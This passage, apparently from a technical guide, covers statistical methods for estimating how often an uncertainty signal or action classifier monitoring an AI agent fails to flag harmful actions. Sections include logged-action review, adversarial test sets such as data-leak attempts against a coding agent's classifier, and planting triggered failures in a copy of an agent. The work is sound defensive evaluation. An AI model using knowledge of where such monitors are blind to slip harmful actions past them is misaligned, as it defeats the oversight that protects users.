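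However, this score favours misses, so the test would produce too few caught cases, which are also needed to calculate the miss rate. With adaptive multilevel splitting, the tester can run a second test with a score that rises as the signal gets louder. Weighted-ensemble sampling can group runs by both harm and signal loudness in a single test. Four levels of harm, each divided into quiet and loud, make eight groups, so a test of 1,000 runs has 125 per group if every group is occupied.

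Whether a run is a miss depends on the signal at its first harmful step, which the signal at a pause may not predict. If the two signals are unrelated, separating quiet runs from loud ones does not help. A tester can check this by comparing the two signals in a small trial. In the same trial, the tester can continue each paused run several times to see whether runs with higher harm scores end in harm more often.

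### Several thresholds from one test

A run's weight in a weighted ensemble doesn't depend on which event the tester is counting. The tester can therefore add up the weights of the missed harmful mispredictions and of all harmful mispredictions from the same test, then divide the first sum by the second. Both sums are unbiased, although their ratio has the small bias described earlier.

The tester can also change the alarm threshold afterwards. Suppose five runs end in harm, with these invented weights and signals:

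| Run | Weight | Signal on first harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.0003 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.0006 | 0.90 |

The total weight is 0.0020. With a threshold of 0.3, only run A is a miss, and the estimated miss rate is 0.20. Raising the threshold to 0.5 adds run B and gives 0.30, and raising it to 0.7 adds run C and gives 0.45. The harmless runs keep their weights too, so the same test gives the false-alarm rate at each threshold. As before, the tester has to log each alarm and let the run continue.

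Liu and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with the story model. They defined the event as a toxicity score of at least 5 and generated stories, then reused those stories to estimate how often the score was at least 3, an event about 6.6 times as common. Three hybrid versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value, and the version that used only the event score gave an estimate 14% too high. Estimates from the two methods with specialised test distributions were about 60% too low, because these methods had learned to produce the original event and rarely generated the milder stories that the new definition added.

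A single test won't be equally precise at every threshold. If the tester separated quiet from loud runs at 0.5, the test may contain very few independent runs with signals below 0.1. A tester who uses these results to choose a threshold should estimate the miss rate there from a fresh test.

### Sudden failures, shared ancestors and saved environments

Splitting needs some sign that harm is approaching. If every run looks equally safe until one in 10,000 deletes the wrong folder, there are no riskier runs to copy. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compared programs that estimate rare events in mathematical models. Some of these models were fault trees, which describe how component failures combine to make a system fail. On fault trees, two programs built for splitting used direct sampling instead, because the most likely failures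 took so few steps that the programs could not derive a useful score.

For one fault tree with a failure probability of 2.2 in 10,000, an importance-sampling program gave an interval about 50 times narrower than either splitting program did after half an hour. On a second tree, this advantage disappeared. Splitting did much better when danger built up gradually. In one model of overflowing queues, the true probability was 9 in 100 million. One splitting program estimated 9.1 in 100 million, with a margin of 0.3, while the importance-sampling program estimated 1.3, with a margin of 0.5, which was about seven times too low.

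A file-handling agent can fail over several steps or in a single line. In the first case, another program changes a file, the agent doesn't check it again, and it then drafts a command based on outdated information. In the second, a mistake such as misusing $HOME may appear in one line. The tester could pause the agent partway through that line, but splitting would help only if the partial line or the model's internal state already shows signs of the mistake.

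Copied runs are also not independent. If 300 harmful runs all descend from the same partial run, they provide little more evidence than one run about how often that early stage occurs, so the number of final runs overstates the evidence. For the best hybrid in the story test, Liu and colleagues report an effective sample size of about 750, which would mean a relative error of about 4% if the runs were independent. Between repetitions, however, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 160% of their average.

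A tester can measure the real error by repeating the whole test and comparing the results, for instance with 20 tests of 500 runs each instead of one test of 10,000.

Finally, branching requires the tester to save a run and continue it several times from the same point. If the run is only text, the tester just copies the text so far. An agent's run also includes its files, running programs, clock and databases. On a disposable virtual machine, the tester can save all of these and give each copy its own machine, so that deleting a file in one copy doesn't change what happens in another.

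Outside services are harder to save, because the tester usually can't rewind another company's server or unsend an email. Simulated services avoid this problem but can behave differently from the real ones. If the environment always responds the same way to the same random numbers, the tester can instead restart each copy from the beginning, reuse the original random numbers up to the pause, and draw new ones from there. The tester then has to save only the random numbers, but each copy takes as much computation as a full run.

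## Using logged cases and existing adversarial test sets

The methods so far assume that the tester can run the agent as often as needed, but many evaluators can't. They may have only a log of a deployed agent's actions and enough money for people to check a few thousand of them, or only a set of difficult cases that someone else put together.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 actions and the uncertainty signal for each. The signal flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check all 1,000 and find 60 harmful mispredictions.

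### What a review of alarms leaves out

All 60 of these cases raised an alarm, so they belong in the denominator of the miss rate but not in the numerator. Any missed mispredictions are among the 99,000 quiet actions, which nobody has checked. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes how to see how much the missing data matter by giving every unobserved case its lowest possible value and then its highest. Here, the miss rate is 0 if no quiet action was harmful and 99,000 / 99,060 = 0.999 if all of them were. The review shows that 6% of alarms were justified, but it barely narrows the range for m.

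Published comparisons can have the same gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions by the company's coding agent. Among sessions that a separate safety pipeline flagged, 2.4% of those using the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 6.3% of those in which people approved each action. These figures don't measure how much harm the pipeline failed to flag.

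Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias, because doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose first test was positive. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the missing definitive results as a missing-data problem. The remedy depends on whether the decision to give a patient the definitive test was related to the unknown outcome in ways the records don't capture.

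### Reviewing a random sample of quiet actions

A random sample avoids that difficulty, because chance alone decides which quiet actions the reviewers check. Suppose they check 2,000 of the 99,000 and find 2 harmful ones. Each checked action stands for 99,000 / 2,000 = 49.5 quiet actions, so

estimated missed cases = 2 × 49.5 = 99

estimated m = 99 / (99 + 60) = 0.62

Without this weighting, the reviewers would have 2 misses among 62 harmful cases and report a miss rate of 0.03.

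Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested this design on algorithms that identify diseases in health records. They checked every patient the algorithm had flagged and a random sample of the rest. Across 162 simulated scenarios, ignoring the sampling overstated sensitivity, which is 1 − m, by 0.129 on average. Using the right weights reduced the average error to about 0.005.

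The estimate of 0.62 is nearly unbiased but very imprecise. For 2 harmful actions out of 2,000, an exact 95% interval is 0.012% to 0.36%, or between 12 and 357 missed cases in the log. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.86. The approximate formula that Tang and colleagues use gives 0.30 to 0.87, but the exact interval is safer with only two misses.

If the log really contains 99 missed cases, the reviewers could get any of these results:

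| Harmful actions among the 2,000 checked | Chance | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.77 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 0.80 or more |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example with 500 patients, in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity because the researchers had found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

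For reviews that find no misses, Tang and colleagues give an exact upper limit on the number of misses in the log. Here that limit is 180, so the miss rate could be as high as 180 / 240 = 0.75, even with no harmful actions among the 2,000 reviewed.

Reviewing more quiet actions is the direct solution, but reducing the standard error in this example from about 0.16 to 0.05 would take about 18,000 quiet reviews. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing the number of reviews in advance, using the algorithm's predicted probabilities to estimate how many cases it missed. That is risky for an uncertainty signal, because confident mistakes get low predicted probabilities. The estimate would be too low, and the planned number of reviews might be too.

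### Three ways the review can go wrong

In a log from real use, an alarm may have stopped the action, so reviewers have to judge whether it would have caused harm. For actions that raised no alarm, they can check what happened. If only 30 of the 60 caught cases would have caused harm, the miss rate is 99 / 129 = 0.77 instead of 99 / 159 = 0.62.

Labelling errors among the quiet actions matter even more, because wrongly labelling one harmless quiet action as harmful raises the estimated number of misses by 49.5. A second reviewer should check every quiet action that the first one labels harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

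The third problem is how to add cases found in other ways, such as through complaints. Suppose users complained about 40 quiet actions, and reviewers confirm that 30 were harmful. The reviewers can count those 30 misses once each, estimate the number of misses among the other 98,960 quiet actions from a random sample of them, and add the two totals. Treating the 40 as a random sample would wrongly imply that three quarters of all quiet actions are harmful.

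Even a weak link between harm and which cases are checked can bias the estimated miss rate. In one set of simulations by Tang and colleagues, the odds of being checked were 1.2 times as high for patients with the disease as for similar patients without it. This lowered the sensitivity estimates, which corresponds to overestimating the miss rate, and made the confidence intervals less reliable.

### Adaptive labelling

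A random sample uses most of its labels on actions that are very unlikely to be harmful, such as reading a file. Marchant and Rubinstein instead choose the cases in small batches and use the labels from each batch to decide what to label next. For a miss rate, their framework works like this:

1. Model the label by estimating how likely each logged action is to be harmful. In the published experiments, the model sorts cases into 256 groups by the tested classifier's score. It can also arrange the groups in a tree so that neighbouring groups share information.
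2. Set the sampling rule. Give each action a probability proportional to √(estimated probability of harm) × c, where c is the current estimate of m for an alarmed action and 1 − m for a quiet one.
3. Draw a batch, label it, and record each action's weight, which is its share of the log divided by its probability of being drawn.
4. Update the label model, the estimate of m and the sampling rule, then draw the next batch.
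5. When the budget runs out, estimate m from all the labels, keeping the weight that each action had when it was drawn.
6. Calculate a confidence region. For one miss rate this is an interval, and for several thresholds at once it is an ellipsoid.

The framework also sets a minimum value for c. Without it, the rule would stop drawing alarmed actions if the reviewers hadn't yet found any misses, because the current estimate of m would be 0. When each case has one fixed label, the framework uses the probability of harm in step 2 instead of its square root, which moves more of the budget to suspicious cases.

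Suppose 1,000 of the quiet actions in the log are deletions in a folder the agent hasn't listed recently. The label model gives each of these a 5% chance of being harmful, and every other quiet action a 0.05% chance. If both figures are right, the square-root rule would divide 3,000 labels as follows.

| Group | Actions in the log | Probability of harm | Labels | Expected harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
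| Alarmed | 1,000 | 6% | 430 | 26 |
| Quiet deletions without a recent listing | 1,000 | 5% | 238 | 12 |
| Other quiet actions | 98,000 | 0.05% | 2,332 | 1.2 |

The standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.12 for the same 3,000 labels. Reviewing every alarm plus a random sample of quiet actions would take about 4,600 labels to match that. But about half of the misses are in the last group, where the reviewers should expect to find only one harmful action, so the formula for the standard error is still very rough. To do much better, the tester would need to know more about which of those 98,000 actions are risky.

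### How well adaptive labelling worked

Marchant and Rubinstein tested the framework on seven data sets with between 20,000 and 676,267 cases. Four involved matching records from two sources, and the others covered insurance claims, card fraud and tweet sentiment. The rarer class ranged from about half of the cases to one in 3,382. They already had all the labels but revealed them only on request, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. They ran every experiment 1,000 times.

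The main target was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are justified). As mentioned earlier, adaptive labelling matched or beat the alternatives on six of the seven sets, measured by the mean squared error of the F1 estimate after 2,000 labels. On one record-matching set, plain random sampling had at least ten times the error of the methods that favoured informative cases.

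Plain sampling was competitive when the classes were more balanced, most clearly for the tweets, about half of which were positive. Its disadvantage was also smaller when estimating overall accuracy, because every label then contributes to the estimate. A sampling rule fixed in advance did about as well as the adaptive one when the classifier's scores were accurate.

Another experiment came closer to measuring a miss rate by estimating precision and recall at every threshold. With 5,000 labels on a data set with about one match per thousand pairs, the adaptive estimates stayed close to the true curve. Estimates from plain sampling varied so much that Marchant and Rubinstein call them essentially useless. These results are encouraging for harm that is about as rare, but the classifiers' scores were fairly good guides to the labels, and an uncertainty signal with a high miss rate is a poor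 guide to harm.

### Why the signal can't be the only guide

Labeling the quiet actions with the highest uncertainty first is a reasonable way to find some errors, but the misses that matter most for the miss rate may be those with the lowest uncertainty.

Suppose that 9,000 of the quiet actions have signals between 0.1 and the alarm threshold of 0.5, and contain 19 misses. The other 90,000 have signals below 0.1 and contain 80 misses. The evaluator trusts the signal, so takes 1,900 of the 2,000 labels for quiet actions from the smaller group and 100 from the larger one. There is a 91% chance that those 100 labels include no misses. The estimated miss rate would be about 19 / 79 = 0.24, although the true rate is 0.62. If the 100 labels include one miss, it is weighted to count as 900 misses, and the estimate rises to about 0.94.

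Even a high uncertainty signal may do little to identify errors. *VERGE* (2026), which describes a system that extracts symptoms of colorectal cancer from doctors' notes, reports a review of 571 cases in which a language model answered that a symptom was absent but with high entropy, a measure of how unsure it was. Only 53 of these answers (9.3%) were wrong. The others were mostly correct answers about ambiguous notes. Because the review covered only high-entropy answers, it can't show how many symptoms the model missed when it was sure.

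Tang and colleagues tried using an algorithm's own score to choose which unflagged patients to check. They tested this on records of breast cancer patients whose outcomes reviewers had already established, so the true sensitivity was known. Even if they had known exactly where misses were most common, the best allocation would have reduced the variance by only 7% to 19%. When they had to estimate this from a small pilot sample, the method didn't consistently beat random sampling.

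Information from outside the uncertainty signal is a better guide. For a file-handling agent, the label model could use whether the command is irreversible, how long ago the agent listed the folder, and whether the user restored a file soon afterwards. A separate model could also rate each action, although it may miss the same mistakes the agent does. Some labels should still come from a plain random sample, in case all of these guides miss the same kind of mistake.

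### Test sets with unknown sampling probabilities

Logs record what happened in deployment, whereas adversarial test sets are made by people writing difficult cases or by a search that rewards failure. These test sets usually come with no record of how likely each case was to be included, so the tester can't calculate the weights p/q.

The raw share of misses in such a set depends heavily on which cases its makers include. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the same version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval for the first figure is about 9% to 30%. The 52 real actions aren't a random sample, because an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards. In a later test on deliberately difficult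 attacks, the classifier missed 7%, and Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic.

Uncertainty signals have the same problem as the classifier, which judges whether an action is dangerous. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested such signals on more than 250 failures of simulated self-driving cars, caused by bad weather, darkness and deliberate faults in the driving network. The best signal, the disagreement among several separately trained networks, caught most of the failures without any false alarms. This is a strong result for unfamiliar conditions, where networks are likely to disagree, but it doesn't show how often the signal would miss a failure on an ordinary sunny road.

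In the running example, the signal misses 10% of harm in routine tasks, 30% in ambiguous ones and 80% in stale-state ones. Suppose people write set A, which has 80 harmful ambiguous cases and 20 harmful stale-state cases. Suppose also that a search for harmful cases, whether or not they raise an alarm, produces set B, which has 10 ambiguous cases and 90 stale-state cases.

| Test set | Ambiguous cases missed | Stale-state cases missed | Share missed |
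|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.40 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 0.75 |

The signal is the same in both tests, and neither result is the true miss rate of 0.525.

### Matching types of case to deployment

The simplest correction is to calculate a miss rate for each type of case and average them according to each type's share of harm in deployment. Ambiguous requests cause 1.80 harmful episodes per 10,000 and stale state causes 3.00, so both sets give

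(1.80 × 0.3 + 3.00 × 0.8) / 4.80 = 0.61

Both sets now give the same wrong estimate as the earlier test without routine tasks, because weighting cannot add a type of case that a set lacks. Matching estimates from different test sets are therefore weak evidence of accuracy if the sets' makers could have overlooked the same types of case.

If the tester knows that routine tasks cause 0.99 harmful episodes per 10,000, they can calculate a range by assuming first that the signal misses none of these episodes and then that it misses all of them. The range is 0.51 to 0.68, which includes the true value.

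Matching also assumes that, within each type, the cases in the set are as easy to miss as real ones. This is unlikely if the set came from a search that rewarded low uncertainty, because the search would keep the stale-state cases that the signal missed and discard the others.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

When types are hard to define, the tester can try to estimate p/q directly. This involves mixing the test cases with a random sample from the log and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a case probability c of coming from the log, its estimated weight is

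w = c / (1 − c) × (number of test cases / number of log cases)

With 1,000 test cases, 10,000 log cases and c = 0.2, the weight is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. When c is close to 1, small changes in c have a large effect on the weight. For example, raising c from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the weight by about ten.

The corresponding method in medicine weights each checked patient by the inverse of an estimated probability of being checked. Tang and colleagues note that it assumes the decision to check a patient depends only on recorded information and the model of that decision is correct. For a test set, the classifier's inputs must therefore include everything that affected both the choice of cases and whether they were misses.

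A less obvious error arises when the test set contains only harmful cases, as A and B do. Suppose the classifier sees only the type of each case and estimates its probabilities perfectly. In the log, ambiguous requests are nine times as common as stale state, so they get nine times the total weight, and both sets give a miss rate of

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

This estimate is too low because it ignores that stale state is much more likely to cause harm. To avoid this error, the makers of the test set also need to keep the harmless cases they tried. They could then use the log to estimate how common each type of case is, and the test set to estimate how often that type causes harm.

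The classifier may also separate test cases from deployment cases too easily. Handwritten tests often look artificial, and GPT-5.2 identified almost all conventional test runs as tests in the experiment described earlier. If a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, every test case has a weight close to zero, and the ratios between those weights provide little information about deployment. Removing the features that distinguish the tests helps only if those features are unrelated to both harm and the signal.

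### Reporting a range

A tester who can't estimate the weights may still be able to limit how much they vary. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*, describe a method by Aronow and Lee that assumes only that the largest weight is at most γ times the smallest. For a set with M misses and C caught cases, the lowest and highest possible miss rates are

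lowest = M / (M + γC)

highest = γM / (γM + C)

With γ = 9, the range is 0.07 to 0.86 for set A and 0.25 to 0.96 for set B. With γ = 2, it is 0.25 to 0.57 for set A and 0.60 to 0.86 for set B. The ranges for γ = 2 don't overlap, so unless sampling error explains the gap, a limit of 2 must be wrong for at least one of the sets.

Miratrix and colleagues applied the method to the maths scores of 847 Aymara students in Chile to estimate the average if every Aymara student had taken the test. The observed average was 502, and with γ = 9 the estimated range was 410 to 591. Assuming the scores were symmetrically distributed narrowed the range to 426 to 578. As they point out, assumptions of this kind are seldom available for yes-or-no outcomes, which include misses.

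Facts about deployment can narrow the range instead. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) does this by requiring the weights to reproduce known figures such as population averages. Suppose the tester knows how harm divides between ambiguous requests and stale state, and is confident that weights within each type differ by at most a factor of 2. Both sets then give a range of 0.48 to 0.73. This range still leaves out routine tasks, because limiting the weights of cases in a set can't account for cases missing from it.

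### Reporting no rate

If none of these assumptions is believable, the tester can report only that the signal missed 40 of the 100 cases in set A. The options compare as follows.

| Method | Main assumption | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the raw share as m | The set has the same mix of harm as deployment | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Match types to their share of harm | Every type is present, with typical cases | 0.61 | 0.61 |
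| Match types, with a range for routine tasks | The share of harm from routine tasks is known | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| Estimate p/q with a classifier | The set includes harmless cases and the classifier sees everything relevant | 0.35 (assumption broken) | 0.35 (assumption broken) |
| Limit the weights to a factor of 9 | Every kind of harmful case could have entered the set | 0.07 to 0.86 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
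| Report no rate | The labels are correct | 40 of 100 missed | 75 of 100 missed |

Test results that don't measure how often a signal fails in use can still show whether it has improved on a particular kind of case. After changing its classifier, Anthropic had outside testers run it on attacks the company had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

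An improvement measured on a test set may be larger or smaller in deployment. If a developer halves the signal's misses on ambiguous requests, the miss rate falls from 0.40 to 0.28 on set A but only from 0.75 to 0.735 on set B. The true miss rate falls from 0.525 to 0.48.

An evaluator with both a log and an adversarial set can use the set to choose which logged actions to label. If a search shows that the signal often misses deletions made without a recent listing, the evaluator can label more of the quiet deletions of this kind. The sampling probabilities come from the log. A random sample of the remaining quiet actions covers mistakes that the search didn't find.

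## Checking a miss-rate estimate before relying on it

A reweighted miss rate can be far off because a few harmful cases carry nearly all the weight, or because the test never reached some kind of harmful case. The tester can find the first problem by checking the weights, but not the second, because cases that never came up have no weights.

### Effective sample size

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size:

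effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A hundred equally weighted cases have an effective sample size of 100. If one case has almost all the weight, the effective sample size is close to 1, no matter how many other cases there are.

Only harmful cases affect the estimate of m, so the tester should leave harmless ones out when calculating the effective sample size. In the earlier test with 1,000 runs of each type, the effective sample size of all 3,000 runs is about 1,020, whether or not a harmful routine case turns up. The effective sample size of the harmful cases alone changes greatly if even one of them is routine.

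| Harmful routine cases | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.0173 | 120 |
| One | 4.41 | 8.84 | 2.2 |

The smaller test missed all the harm in routine tasks, which is 17% of the total, even though its effective sample size of 120 seems adequate. The larger test, with 100,000 routine runs, gives a much better estimate, yet its effective sample size should be about 116. A tester who compared only these two sample sizes would see no reason to prefer the larger test.

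Yang and colleagues used effective sample size to adjust the training of their test model. They calculated it over all runs until a tenth of the runs contained the event, then over only those that did. They treated it only as rough feedback, because the weights in a batch can look even when the model misses other ways the event can happen.

### Harm that the test has not reached

In the running example, the tester can find the gap by counting harmful cases separately for each situation. A thousand routine runs without harm are still consistent with a harm probability of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Since routine tasks make up 99% of use, they could cause about 30 harmful episodes per 10,000, compared with 4.8 from the other two situations, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.95.

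This works only for situations on the tester's list. For anything else, direct sampling puts an upper limit on the probability of harm without further assumptions about the failures. If N direct runs contain no harm of a new kind, the probability of that kind is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. The tester would need about 52,000 direct runs to rule out an unknown kind of failure that causes a tenth as much harm as everything in the running example.

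### Other checks

In the clock example, the cross-entropy method missed the slow clocks and estimated the probability of harm at 32 in a million instead of 63. The other checks differ in how well they perform on this example. The table shows the expected results of four checks on a final test of 1,000 runs.

| Check | Result | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size of the harmful runs | 181, from 591 harmful runs | No |
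| Repeating the whole procedure 20 times | Estimates all close to 32 in a million | No |
| 1,000 runs from a bell curve three times as wide as in deployment | 63 in a million, with a relative error of 14% | Yes |
| 1,000 direct runs, counting clock errors above 2 in either direction | 4.6%, compared with a weighted estimate of 2.3% | Yes |

Repetition works better when a test occasionally reaches the cases it usually misses. If the tester repeats the test 20 times, with 1,000 runs of each type each time, there is an 86% chance that at least one repetition contains a harmful routine case and gives a sharply different estimate from the rest. But close agreement between repetitions is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Parulekar and Liu found that their splitting estimates for any one token varied little between repetitions, compared with how much the errors varied between tokens.

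A second test distribution is most useful if it comes from a different search or a different danger score. Two searches guided by the same score may overlook the same failures. The tester should compare the estimates of P(missed) and P(caught) separately, because equal relative errors in both cancel in the miss rate.

Widening the test distribution, as in the third check, becomes impractical when there are many disturbances. If the tester also tripled the spread of nine other disturbances that don't affect harm, the weights would vary so much that direct sampling would be more precise.

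For the looser threshold, a tester could count every episode in which the agent destroyed a file it had predicted it would leave alone, even if a backup exists. If this happens in 1 of 500 episodes, 20,000 direct runs should contain about 40 such cases, enough for a relative error of about 16%. The looser threshold should depend on what happened to the files, not on the score that guided the search, because a score that ignores slow clocks would ignore them at any threshold. This check also can't reveal failures that have no milder version, such as a single wrong command that removes a whole personal folder.

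The shape of the largest weights gives some warning of huge weights to come. In many tests, the share of weights above a large value t falls roughly as t^(−1/k). The average squared weight is finite only if k is below 0.5. For two bell curves with the same centre,

k = 1 − (test variance / deployment variance)

If the test curve has half the deployment standard deviation, k is 0.75. The tester can estimate k by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights. This needs plenty of large weights, and it doesn't help when the weights take only three values, as in the running example. A simpler figure there is the heaviest case's share of the total, which is 2% without a harmful routine case and 67% with one.

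Finally, the tester can plant failures by changing a copy of the agent so that it does harm whenever a chosen trigger occurs, such as a folder name with a particular ending. The tester also sets how often the trigger occurs in the deployment distribution. Some planted failures should raise an alarm and others should not. A colleague who doesn't know the triggers then runs the whole procedure. If the procedure finds 20 out of 20 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of failures like them. Real failures may be harder to find, particularly those nobody on the team has imagined.

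### Certifiable importance sampling

An estimate can pass every check and still be wrong. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) look for a guarantee against such errors. They consider systems whose inner workings are unknown or too complicated to analyse, but where the tester knows the probabilities of the disturbances and can change them.

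They first prove that a standard test can go wrong without visible signs. In their example, a disturbance follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails above γ or below −kγ, where k is now a number between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the upper region and centres the test distribution on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the relative error calculated from the test stays small and the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone.

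Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 1,380 in a million, almost all of it from the lower region. A test of 10,000 runs centred on 4 would give an estimate of about 32 in a million, which is 44 times too low, with a reported relative error of 2%.

To avoid this, the test distribution needs a component for every dominating point, which is roughly the most likely failure in its own part of the failure region. In a black-box system, the tester can't be sure of having found them all, so Arief and colleagues estimate the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

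Their method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme and none of them milder will also cause a failure. Under this assumption, if one run is harmless, all milder combinations of disturbances are harmless too.

Suppose a file-handling agent faces two independent disturbances, the time since it last listed a folder and the number of other programs writing to that folder. The tester runs three combinations of these and uses the assumption to infer the results of four more.

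| Time since listing | No other program (95%) | One (4.5%) | Two or more (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute (90%) | Safe | Safe | Unknown |
| 1 to 10 minutes (9%) | Safe | Safe (tested) | Harmful (tested) |
| Over 10 minutes (1%) | Safe (tested) | Unknown | Harmful |

The harmful combinations have a total probability of 0.05%, which is a lower bound. Adding the two unknown combinations gives an upper bound of 0.545%. The tester should try the top-right combination next, because it accounts for most of the gap between the bounds. If it is safe, the upper bound falls to 0.095%.

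With continuous disturbances, the method works in two stages:

1. Collect safe and failing runs with any search method, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Then move the network's cutoff until everything it calls safe lies inside the region that the harmless runs have proved safe.
2. Find the dominating points of the remaining region, build a test distribution around them, and use importance sampling to estimate the region's probability.

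The second stage needs no further simulation, because the network already defines the region. A poor network makes the upper bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. The tester could skip the network and use the proven-safe region directly, but that region's jagged edge creates many unnecessary dominating points. In a driving experiment, this simpler version had 5,644 dominating points, while the network version had 42.

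### What the experiments found

The first experiment had two disturbances and failure probabilities as low as 4 in 10²⁴. Cross-entropy with a single bell curve gave estimates that were consistently about 50% too low, usually with a reported error below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The new method's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though its first stage used runs from the inaccurate single-curve method. Cross-entropy with two bell curves also did well, but a tester wouldn't normally know that two were needed.

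In the second experiment, the system failed whenever five disturbances together lay too far from the centre. This failure region had infinitely many dominating points, and the cross-entropy estimates were too low even with 75 bell curves. The new upper bounds held again. In a third experiment, on a random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

The fourth experiment is closest to real safety testing. A simulated car followed another whose driver changed the throttle at random 15 times in a minute. Single-curve cross-entropy and splitting gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues take this as a sign that the stable estimates were too low. Direct sampling produced no crashes, so the bounds had no independent value to be compared with. The researchers supported the monotonicity assumption with plots of pairs from the first five of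 the 15 throttle changes, which are reasonable evidence but not proof.

According to one study, 1,000 simulation runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to estimate a bound on the crash probability with a relative error of about 1%, whereas direct sampling would take 3.7 months. The 1% is the error in estimating the bound and doesn't measure how close the bound is to the crash probability itself.

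Monotonicity is hard to justify for a language-model agent. A long delay might be safer than a short one because it might prompt the agent to list the folder again. Written requests have no natural order from mild to extreme. Because the agent chooses its words randomly, one harmless run doesn't prove that even the same combination is safe. Arief and colleagues suggest mapping other problems into a space where monotonicity holds, but leave this for future work.

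### An upper bound on the miss rate

For a miss rate, an upper bound on failures is only half of what the tester needs. The numerator has to be as large as the evidence allows and the denominator as small:

m ≤ (upper bound on P(missed)) / (lower bound on P(harm))

In the running example, P(missed) is 3.04 and P(harm) is 5.79 per 10,000. If the bounds are 3.6 and 4.8, the miss rate is at most 0.75. The tester can do better by bounding the caught cases instead:

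m ≤ (upper bound on P(missed)) / (upper bound on P(missed) + lower bound on P(caught))

If P(caught) is at least 2.3 per 10,000, this gives 0.61. An upper bound on P(caught) would not work, because it would lower the result.

The method of Dietrich and colleagues, which caps the weights by mixing in deployment cases, can supply these bounds without assuming monotonicity. In full, the margin it adds to the weighted average is

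margin = √(2V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × ln(2/β) × largest weight / (3 × (N − 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted results, N is the number of runs, and 1 − β is the confidence level. Subtracting the same margin gives a lower bound. To have 95% confidence in the miss rate, the tester can compute each of the two bounds at 97.5% confidence.

The next table shows this for a million runs of the running example, assuming that the rest of the test distribution is ideal, with equal numbers of missed and caught cases.

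| Share drawn from deployment | Largest possible weight | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.56 |
| 100% (direct sampling) | 1 | 0.63 |

When only 10% of the runs come from deployment, the bound is worse than direct sampling gives, even though the other 90% are ideal. The method has to allow for failures that the learned distribution never reaches, and only the deployment cases provide evidence about them. A tester who wants a guarantee should therefore use a larger share of deployment cases than one who wants only a precise estimate.

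### Scoring an estimator against known answers

Before trusting a method to estimate an unknown miss rate, a tester can try it on planted failures or other events with known probabilities. Which method looks best can depend on the error measure.

A common measure of an estimate's accuracy is the squared relative error, (estimate / true value − 1)². An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so no underestimate scores worse than 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. Yang and colleagues found that their estimates for a token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion were the worst in the comparison and mostly too low, but showed the largest improvement over direct sampling by this measure.

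They prefer to measure the error in orders of magnitude:

log error = |log₁₀(estimate / true value)|

Researchers can score an estimation method by repeating the estimate many times and taking the 95th percentile of the error. A score of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true value. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time gets an infinite score. The score doesn't reflect how large the worst 5% of errors are, which matters to a tester who can run only one estimate.

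Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose which kind of error costs more. For a true probability P and an estimate E,

loss = ∫ from P to E of (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt

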